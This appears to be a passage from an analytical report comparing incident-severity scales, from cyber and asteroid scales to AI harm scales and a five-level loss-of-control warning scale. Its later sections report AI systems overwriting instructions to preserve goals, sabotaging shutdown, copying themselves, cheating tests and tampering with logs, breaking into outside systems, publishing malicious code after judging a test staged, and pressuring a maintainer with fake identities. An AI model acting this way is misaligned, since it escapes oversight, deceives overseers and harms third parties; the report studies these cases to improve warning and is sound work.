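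The government also has a numerical scoring system for incidents. As the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, describes it, the score covers eight categories: functional impact, observed activity, the location of that activity, the type of attacker, information impact, recoverability, dependency between sectors, and potential impact. Each answer has a score and each category has a weight. The result is a weighted mean between 0 and 100:

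score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

Here s is the score for a category, w is its weight, and the eight weights add up to 1. The resulting number determines a colour-coded priority. When a federal body reports an incident, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives that body a rating within an hour under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*.

Because the score is a mean, a permanent loss can get a lower priority than damage that is easy to repair. If all eight weights are equal, an incident with permanent damage that scores 100 for recoverability and 20 in every other category averages 30. An easily repaired incident that scores 0 for recoverability and 40 in every other category averages 35. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum priority for unrecoverable incidents.

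Missing answers also lower the score. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version with illustrative values, counts an unanswered question as zero and warns that the score is not accurate until the user has answered them all. With equal weights, an incident that deserves 60 in every category would get 45 if two answers were missing. The White House noted that responders may not know early on who is behind an attack, so at least one answer is likely to be missing when the first rating is due. A better form would show the highest and lowest scores still possible.

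### The Torino scale for asteroids

The Torino scale gives the public a single number, from 0 to 10, for how much concern an approaching asteroid or comet deserves. According to FOX Weather's *What is the 'Torino Scale' when it comes to asteroid impact risk?*, Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the scale, and astronomers adopted it in 1999. The number depends on the probability of a collision and the energy of the impact, and astronomers usually lower it as they learn more. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* recommends always giving the date of the close approach along with the number, because the same level means something different for an approach next month than for one in eighty years.

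An asteroid's level can rise before it falls, even when nobody has made a mistake, because early observations give only a rough orbit. Suppose an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every point is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1.3%. If more observations cut the line to 100,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 13%. If the next observations cut it to 20,000 kilometres and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. If the original 1.3% was sound, the asteroid will miss in almost 99 of 100 such alarms.

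An object can rate high on an asteroid scale before later observations lower the rating. In March 2013, astronomers gave comet C/2013 A1 about a 1 in 1,250 chance of hitting Mars, which would have been Level 6 on a Martian version of the scale. Later observations reduced the chance, and the comet passed Mars in 2014.

The public did not see these changes as normal. In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Binzel said that warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, "the opposite of what was intended". Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, complained that people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next, which hurt the programme's credibility.

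Levels 2 to 4 of the Torino Scale originally described objects "meriting concern". Universe Today's *Torino Scale Revised* reports that the 2005 revision changed this to "meriting attention by astronomers" and emphasised that further tracking would almost always bring the level down to 0. The new wording directs low-level warnings to astronomers, who can track the object, and prepares everyone else for the warning to be withdrawn.

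The Torino scale combines an object's impact probability and energy into one number, which can hide serious harm. Any object with an energy below one megaton of TNT gets a 0, even if it is certain to hit. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was a 0 because its energy was about half a megaton, but it injured more than a thousand people.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

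Asteroid ratings come down because astronomers keep observing, but the US terrorism alert had no comparable mechanism for lowering its level. In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the government announced the Homeland Security Advisory System, with five levels from green ("low") through blue, yellow and orange to red ("severe"). Reese (2005), in *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a report for Congress, found that the level had never been below yellow and that officials had raised it to orange six times. They cited intelligence each time but gave details about possible targets only twice. They named specific places only in August 2004, when they warned financial institutions in New York, Washington and New Jersey.

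Each colour had a list of protective measures that federal agencies were required to take. States, companies and the public received the same list as a recommendation, but it was of little use to them. The list for yellow, for example, included more surveillance of critical locations. Some cities created their own measures for orange, such as cancelling police leave or requiring officers to carry masks against chemical and biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a public web page, advised people to prepare an emergency kit, stay vigilant and report suspicious activity. That advice would be reasonable at any level, so a change of colour gave ordinary households nothing new to do.

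National alerts were also expensive for people far from the threat. Knake described how a bomb threat against New York's financial sector would make West Coast ports pay overtime for guard patrols.

The threat level rarely changed. The Associated Press (2009) reported that, as of September 2009, it had not changed since 2006. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) listed the country at yellow and airlines at orange in November 2010, the same levels as in August 2009. According to FEDweek, officials never used green or blue, so they used at most three of the scale's five levels.

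An official task force reviewed the system in 2009. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) quotes its finding of "indifference" at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. But in the text that Security Debrief reproduces, the task force said the system had worked reasonably well for institutions such as police forces, local governments and companies, which had prepared detailed plans for each level. Members were evenly split over whether to keep the colours, but agreed that any graded system needed substantial reform.

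The task force saw the difficulty of lowering the alert level as a central weakness, writing that "the escalators need to run both ways". Officials probably hesitate because they will be blamed if they lower an alert and an attack follows, but face few consequences for leaving it too high. The task force proposed that a raised alert return to a "guarded" baseline within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. It also wanted three levels instead of five, alerts for particular regions or industries, and a public explanation after each alert.

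The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) shows how little the colours conveyed. During a discussion of the review, one council member assumed that most big cities had been at orange since the 2001 attacks, and the chair replied that most of the country was still at yellow.

In 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which was meant to issue specific warnings that people could act on. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis, found that the new system had issued no alerts since it began and called it as broken as the old one. The lack of alerts alone does not prove that the system was broken, because there may have been no threat specific enough to announce. Still, requiring precise information can keep officials from issuing any warning, much as a vague scale can let them stay at yellow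 for years.

### How AI differs

A radioactive release weakens as it disperses and decays, but each copy of a program is as capable as the original. Computer worms spread by copying themselves long before AI agents existed. The IAEA asks countries to share events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible. If, as an illustration, an AI-driven intrusion doubled its number of victims every hour, it would climb one level of a tenfold scale every 3.3 hours and seven levels in those 24 hours. Raters who graded only what had happened so far would publish levels that were already badly out of date. The cyber schema handles rapid spread better because its levels include what an incident could still do.

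AI threats can also change in response to being assessed, which asteroids can't. Attackers can read the published criteria and stay just below a level, and an AI model that can recognise a test might behave well until the test is over. Clean test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than clean observations of an asteroid's orbit. The 15-day rule for terrorism alerts has the same weakness when applied to AI, since a level could fall because an adversary had gone quiet. INES doesn't address this problem because the IAEA excludes malicious acts from it.

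AI threats also lack an agreed physical quantity comparable to terabecquerels or megatons. The number of victims and the cost can measure harm already done. IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) describes how the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre grades cyber incidents from 1 to 5 on factors like these. Such factors are little help in rating a warning like the Medicare breach, which had almost no victims. Nobody has a factor for converting failed break-ins into equivalent successful ones, as nuclear raters do for converting a plutonium release into its iodine equivalent.

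Defence in depth would be the easiest part of INES to adapt, because it depends on which safeguards failed. In the Medicare case, a rater could count three failures: at OpenAI, at the portal and in the government's monitoring. But a nuclear rater also needs to know the worst that could have happened if every safeguard had failed. Engineers can estimate that from the material in a reactor's core, whereas there is no accepted way to estimate it for an AI agent with internet access.

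## Scales that grade the harm AI causes

AI harm has no common physical unit, so researchers have built scales that use deaths, dollars and numbers of people affected. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has applied one such scale to 1,600 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

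### The MIT scale

The tracker's kinds of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In an early version of CSET's framework, annotators gave each incident one overall grade on a five-level scale, from "negligible" to "critical". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe. Near misses counted as much as actual harm, so an incident was severe if a few people died or almost died. CSET's next framework, described in *Adding structure to AI Harm*, left severity grades to future versions.

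Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, adopted ten kinds of harm from CSET and gave each one five levels, with numerical criteria where possible. The table shows four of the ten. Its wording follows *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the scale for a survey of experts.

| Level | Lives | Money | Privacy | Human and civil rights |
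|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most limited restrictions |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
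| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy | Abolition of rights, or violations affecting millions across continents |

The other six kinds are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of groups, and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added psychological harm, harm to public knowledge, and child sexual exploitation.

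### Whether a level means the same thing in every column

The death and dollar anchors at each level imply an exchange rate between lives and money. Level 3 runs from one death or $1 million to 99 deaths or $100 million, which implies about $1 million per death. Level 4 starts at the same rate but ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. At the bottom of Level 5, the rate rises to $100,000. Probably no one chose these rates deliberately. They follow from setting the death and dollar anchors separately, and they produce odd rankings. For example, a fraud that costs a bank $150 million and injures nobody ranks above an accident that kills 99 people.

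Harms to privacy and rights are even harder to compare with deaths. The MediSecure attack exposed the data of 12.9 million people, which would put it at Level 4, the same level as mass casualties. In the rights column, Levels 2 and 3 can both involve thousands of people, so a rater has to distinguish "severe restrictions" from "major violations". An authoritarian takeover of one country and a loss of $100 million are both Level 4.

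Mylius does not claim that levels are equivalent across kinds of harm. That is reasonable for the tracker, which keeps the scores separate, but it is a problem for the survey. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the survey's definitions, notes that experts had to use the highest level whenever a risk could do several kinds of harm. This worst-score rule only works if each level is equally severe for every kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that this may not be the case. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and they think fixing the anchors would take a separate study.

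*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for graded scales of deaths and damage, and suggests that some could be specific to a sector or type of harm. Specialised scales would make grades more consistent within hospitals or within banking, but a minister choosing between a hospital case and a banking case would still need a way to compare grades across the two scales.

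### A language model as the rater

The tracker uses a language model to rate incidents because people could not keep up with the volume. In the version Mylius describes, the model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms by kind. In a second request, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The model also writes a short reason for each decision so a person can trace mistakes.

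Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. Most of these differences were in columns that rely on descriptions rather than numbers. Two levels on this scale separate an incident with injuries from one with hundreds of deaths.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a weighted version of kappa that counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level one. A score of 0.31 is conventionally considered only "fair". The reviewers then agreed on a single set of ratings, and the researchers compared eight language models' ratings with it. Several models' agreement with that set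 was 0.31 or higher.

This does not establish that the models rate as well as people. The two reviewers were compared with each other, while each model was compared with a consensus that had already removed some of the noise in individual ratings. Either reviewer would probably have agreed more closely with the consensus than with the other reviewer. The reviewers' 0.31 is also a low score to match, although kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall in one level. Ten incidents can't show much about agreement on catastrophes, where a wrong grade matters most.

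Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time across all the classifications in the study, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. A consistent model can still repeat an error. The MIT group plans to run a larger study and hold back some human-reviewed incidents to test later versions.

### What the ratings show

Most reported incidents are mild on any one measure. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* had rated by 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them (78%) were at Level 1 and 10 (0.7%) were at Level 5. For direct environmental damage, the tracker rated only one incident above Level 1.

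The 78% of incidents rated Level 1 include some with no reported harm of that kind, as well as those with small losses. Level 5 starts at $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on the version of the scale. Ten separate AI incidents with direct losses that large would be surprising, so someone should check the Level 5 ratings by hand.

Giudici and colleagues wanted to rank kinds of harm without assuming that the levels are equally far apart, an assumption that makes averages of levels misleading. They began with a measure from *AI Harmonics* (2025), the area under a curve of each level's rank against the share of incidents at or below that level. For direct harm, toxic or malicious content scored highest, at 0.359, and environmental damage scored lowest, at 0.250.

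The measure appears to bring the assumption back in. The ranks are evenly spaced, and the ratings run from 0 to 5, so if straight lines join the points, the area is

area = (average level + 0.5) / 6

If every incident were at Level 1, the area would be 0.25, which is almost exactly the published figure for environmental damage. On this reading, the area is the average level on a different scale, so both give the same ranking.

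Their main analysis combines three ratings for each kind of harm: direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the reports. They count the incidents at each of the five levels for each kind of harm, then use a version of the Gini index, economists' measure of income inequality, to calculate how unevenly the counts are spread. Environmental damage now ranks highest, at 0.461, and malicious content lowest, at 0.359.

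The order reverses because this index measures how concentrated incidents are at a single level. By its formula, a kind of harm would score 0.462 whether all its incidents were at Level 1 or all were at Level 5. Environmental damage leads because nearly all of its ratings are negligible. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, but they also suggest that it could identify harms that need more attention. Their own figures don't support that suggestion for environmental damage.

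A simpler comparison needs only the order of the levels. For each kind of harm, an analyst can calculate the share of incidents that reach Level 2 or above, Level 3 or above, and so on. If one kind has the larger share at every level, it is worse however far apart the levels are. If it has the larger share at only some levels, the ranking depends on the distances between levels, which no statistical method can determine.

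### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues used the scale to assess future harm from AI in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years, so ten points on Level 5 meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did this twice, first for a future without additional AI safeguards and then for one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

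For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
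| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Safeguards lowered the expected severity of every risk, but all 24 still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Risks that stayed above 10% included environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes, the risk closest to loss of control, fell by eight percentage points to 9%. Each expert had to imagine what the safeguards would be, so the drop does not measure the effect of any particular policy.

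These percentages cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap heavily and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate. If eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85%.

"Catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion qualifies, but the question is unclear about whether it must come from a single event. One expert thought losses from biased AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. Five years of such losses would add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. The designers had raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year, but the change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

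The panel may have been more worried than most people who know the field. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a risk may tend to rate it highly. Most of those who gave a location were in Europe or North America, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The panel was also not independent of other work on AI severity, because the paper's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, include Mylius, Caputo and Tkeshelashvili.

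The forecasts and the incident record differ widely on environmental harm. The tracker has almost no environmental incidents above the bottom level, while the experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. Only 34 panel members claimed expertise in that risk, which makes the figure less reliable than most. But both results can be right, because the energy use of data centres causes damage gradually and rarely leads to anything a database would record as an incident.

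### Six levels instead of five

The probabilistic method of Wisakanto and colleagues comes with its own scale of six Harm Severity Levels.

| Level | Name | Starts at | Ratio of top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 death | about 21 |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 deaths | about 34 |
| 3 | Severe | 700 deaths | about 55 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 deaths | about 89 |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million deaths | about 144 |
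| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million deaths | no upper limit |

The ratios are consecutive numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Multiplying them and rounding gives the boundaries: 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700, and 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000. Because the ratios grow, the bands widen towards the top. Wisakanto and colleagues say the widening reflects how harm from AI can cascade through society, but they also chose where to start the sequence so that the levels would be practical, so the boundaries are a convention.

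The six-level scale sets its levels in deaths, then translates them into money, lost jobs and other measures. This is better than filling in each column separately, because it forces the designer to choose an exchange rate between deaths and the other measures. The six-level scale also puts 200 deaths and 900,000 deaths two levels apart, while the MIT scale puts them at the same level. The MIT scale is finer at the bottom, where most real incidents fall, because it has two levels for harm that kills nobody.

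The scales use different names for the same harm, so an official who hears only the names would not know that they describe the same incident. If a warehouse robot killed one worker, the incident would be "severe" on CSET's early scale, "substantial" on MIT's and "marginal but non-trivial" on this one.

### Why a count is not a rate

If severe AI incidents double from 10 to 20 in a year while AI use grows fivefold, the rate of incidents per use falls by 60%. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that most AI incident data can't show whether systems are getting more dangerous, because nobody knows how much they were used. Better detection or more news coverage could also raise the count.

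Self-driving cars are the exception because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven and compare companies. For deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people, there is no record of how many exist or how many people see them. This gap affects much of the tracker's data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images.

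Even with good records, the rate of harm depends on the denominator. A hospital might use AI in 1,000 patient visits, where it informs 5,000 clinical decisions and produces 200,000 outputs, most of which no doctor sees. If five patients are harmed, the rate is 5 per 1,000 visits, 1 per 1,000 decisions or 1 per 40,000 outputs. A software supplier would presumably prefer to report the last because it is the lowest. None of these rates shows whether AI caused the harm, which would require comparing these patients with patients treated without it.

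Calculating an incident rate for AI agents requires the total number of runs, which often only the developer knows. OpenAI knows how many runs it reviewed before it found the Medicare breach, but outsiders have been told only "billions". Runs can last seconds or days, so hours of activity might be a fairer basis for comparison.

Dividing severe incidents by all reported incidents does not solve the problem, because reporting to the database is voluntary. The tracker shows that fewer toxic-content incidents are rated "negligible" each year. This could mean that the content is getting worse or that people no longer report mild cases, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

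### What harm scales leave out

The MIT group acknowledges that a scale that grades single incidents misses harm that builds up across many of them, such as job losses. The survey could include such harm because it asked about risks over five years. But its experts struggled to rate the welfare of AI systems, since the ten columns covered only harm to people, their institutions and the environment.

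The scales also include little about whether the damage can be repaired. The lowest level of CSET's early scale covered only harm that was "easily remedied". The MIT scale includes reversibility only in its environmental column, where damage goes from "minor, reversible" at Level 1 to "irreversible" at Level 4. For money, lives, privacy and the other categories, raters grade only the size of the harm.

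As a result, a large but repairable harm can outrank a small but permanent one. If a bank's AI system sends $50 million to the wrong accounts and the bank recovers all of it within a week, the initial loss is Level 3, and the scale has no rule for recovered money. If someone steals a copy of a powerful AI model but has not yet used it, a rater who looks only at damage to others might give Level 1, even though the developer may never recover every copy.

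Adding reversibility as an eleventh column would work poorly under the worst-score rule, because any permanent harm, however small, could score 5 and raise the whole incident to the top level. A separate grade for how hard the harm is to stop or undo would keep reversibility distinct from severity.

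## Five warning levels for loss of control

IST's warning scale grades how AI systems behave. Its method comes from intelligence agencies, which try to detect an attack before it begins.

### Indicators and indications

US analysts developed the method, called Indications and Warning, after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and military equipment build-ups. An indicator is a possible sign that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. Resisting shutdown is an indicator because it could signal progress towards loss of control. The tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism are an indication because researchers observed this resistance.

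IST proposes seven indicators. The examples in the table come from its report.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply | In a test, Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to preserve its earlier goals |
| Manipulation | Exploits people who are easy to influence, or settings with weak oversight | Models learned to target vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total |
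| Deception | Creates false beliefs through lies or omissions | GPT-4 told a worker hired online that it had a vision impairment |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to another server |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools, data or human help beyond what people have allowed | None |
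| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | A game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting coins |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe or truthful with use | User ratings rewarded persuasive answers over true ones |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments and in real use, but they do not assign any of their cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. Some would fit. For example, GPT-4 got a person's help by lying, and the models that copied themselves were using a server without permission. By August 2026, IST had graded three incidents, and unauthorised resource acquisition was the only indicator it found in all of them.

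An indicator is useful only if it is more common in systems heading for loss of control than in other systems. Cold War analysts could check their indicators against how armies had prepared for earlier wars. Nobody has seen the full loss of control that IST describes, so nobody can check IST's indicators this way.

Suppose 5% of systems are heading for loss of control and 90% of those show a particular indicator. If 10% of the other systems also show it, a system with the indicator has a 32% chance of heading for loss of control. If 60% of the others show it, the chance is only about 7%. Several leading models have already shown some of these behaviours in tests, so a single observation is probably weak evidence. Tkeshelashvili (2026) similarly writes in *Something Mysterious Is Happening* that the behaviours could signal progress towards loss of control "if observed consistently".

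### Levels 0 to 5

The table gives the conditions for each level. "Production" means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Name | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium | Several research findings of the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; behaviour in real use is still sporadic |
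| 3 | High | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
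| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with cascading effects on connected systems or critical infrastructure |

IST joins many of these conditions with semicolons or "and/or", so raters can't tell whether a level needs one of them or several. The short version in the online summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also leaves out two of the three conditions for Level 3, including the one about two indicators in the same system.

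IST chose a graded scale because its working group expected loss of control to develop gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite several existing scales as templates, including the UK's terrorism threat levels and the US cyber schema. A terrorism threat level describes the situation of a whole country, while the cyber schema grades one incident at a time. IST's scale has been used both ways. In February Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discussed where the world might be on it, and in August IST used it to grade particular incidents.

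When the scale is used to measure the world's situation, the level can't fall. Level 0 requires that nobody has seen any indication, even in a laboratory. IST sets no date after which old findings stop counting, so the world can never return to Level 0. The US terrorism alert had a similar problem because officials rarely lowered it.

The February report takes no position on the current level, which it treats as beyond the scope of its research. Its evidence was already enough for Level 2, because it included an isolated production incident and several studies of self-preserving behaviour.

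### Six variables in one number

A rater has to consider at least six factors: where the behaviour appeared, how often it appeared, how many indicators occurred together, whether the system concealed its actions, how much harm it did, and whether people could correct it. These factors can point to different levels for the same case.

Claude 3 Opus overwrote its instructions in a test. The test took place in a laboratory, which suggests Level 1, but several studies have found the same kind of self-preserving behaviour, which suggests Level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also classify the test as both scheming and self-preservation, and two indicators in the same system suggest Level 3.

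The range is just as wide for the AI coding assistant that deleted a company's database and created fake records. As an isolated production incident, this case belongs at Level 2. But it also meets three of the conditions for Level 4: it involved concealment, it caused measurable harm, and IST found three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming).

Those three indicators all rest on one act. The fake records were deceptive, helped the assistant avoid correction, and hid what it was doing, so they counted as three indicators and then again as concealment. A system that does something equally dangerous in the open would get a lower grade. The number of indicators is therefore a poor measure of severity unless IST narrows the definitions so that they no longer overlap.

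The conditions also lack numerical boundaries. IST does not specify how many incidents count as "widespread", over what period, or out of how many uses. "Measurable" harm could be as little as one dollar. Raters would probably agree on extreme cases, but they need the most help with the ones in between. IST has not published a test of whether two raters would choose the same level.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* treats severity and persistence as separate variables. Its lowest degree, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are too mild and too easy to interrupt to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. This gives raters a firmer boundary than "measurable harm". But raters cannot use an economic threshold to warn about an agent that has not yet done any damage, and IST set out to provide that kind of warning.

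### The step from Level 3 to Level 4

A note accompanying the scale describes a threshold above which systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". Below it, timely intervention can still prevent escalation. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), published the same day as the report, co-author Ritika Verma similarly distinguished Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people could still, in theory, undo the situation. They can at Level 3, but at Level 4 their ability to do so "may start to break down".

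None of the published conditions for Level 4 depends on whether the system can still be safely restored. The coding assistant met three of them, but people quickly contained the incident. The condition about undermining safety mechanisms comes closest, but an operator can often turn a disabled safeguard back on.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose an agent misunderstands a task and posts a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a public website. The agent hides nothing, and nobody has yet used the model to cause harm. This is an isolated incident at Level 2 under the published conditions, but it is at least Level 4 under Verma's question, because strangers may already have downloaded copies that nobody can recover.

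Her wording is also weaker than the note's, and a minister who hears "Level 4" needs to know which meaning applies. If reversal is only starting to get harder, officials still have time to try ordinary measures, but if those measures have already failed, officials should be deciding what they are willing to destroy.

Level 5 complicates this further, because one of its conditions is that corrective measures are ineffective. The best way to reconcile the levels is probably to reserve Level 4 for cases where only destructive measures would work, and Level 5 for cases where nothing would. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) begins with almost the same distinction, separating scenarios in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible".

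The simplest fix would be to make reversibility the test for Level 4 and to treat concealment, harm and the number of indicators as reasons to investigate whether a case has reached that level. This would require a definition of safe restoration, which IST does not give.

### Three sets of incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models with reduced safeguards communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

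*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, says about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them cooperated in the break-in. Hugging Face's own timeline lists roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. But one agent, quoted in a discussion of the paper, called another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part.

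Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Two days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

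The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. This happened in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, the earliest of them in April. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay", but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

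On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own hacking tests. According to IST, the report recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer recognised the attempt and rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

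| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Most serious AISI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators that IST found | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation |
| Concealment | Attempts to tamper with logs | None in IST's account | Fake identities |
| Harm | Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure | Intrusions at three organisations; malicious code on 15 systems | No evidence of any |
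| Who stopped or found it | Hugging Face, during the attack | Anthropic, in a later review | The project's maintainer |

### Why Level 2 is too low

The Institute for Security and Technology placed all of these incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached production systems and every case involved unauthorised resource acquisition. Both reasons justify a grade of at least 2, but they do not rule out a higher one.

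The rating depends largely on whether "production" refers to the AI system or to the systems that the agents reached. If it refers to the AI system, a rater could argue for Level 1, because all of these incidents happened in controlled evaluations and the Hugging Face attack mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If it refers to the systems that the agents reached, Hugging Face's database certainly qualifies. IST uses the second meaning, which is more sensible because the victims of an attack are no better off if it began as a test.

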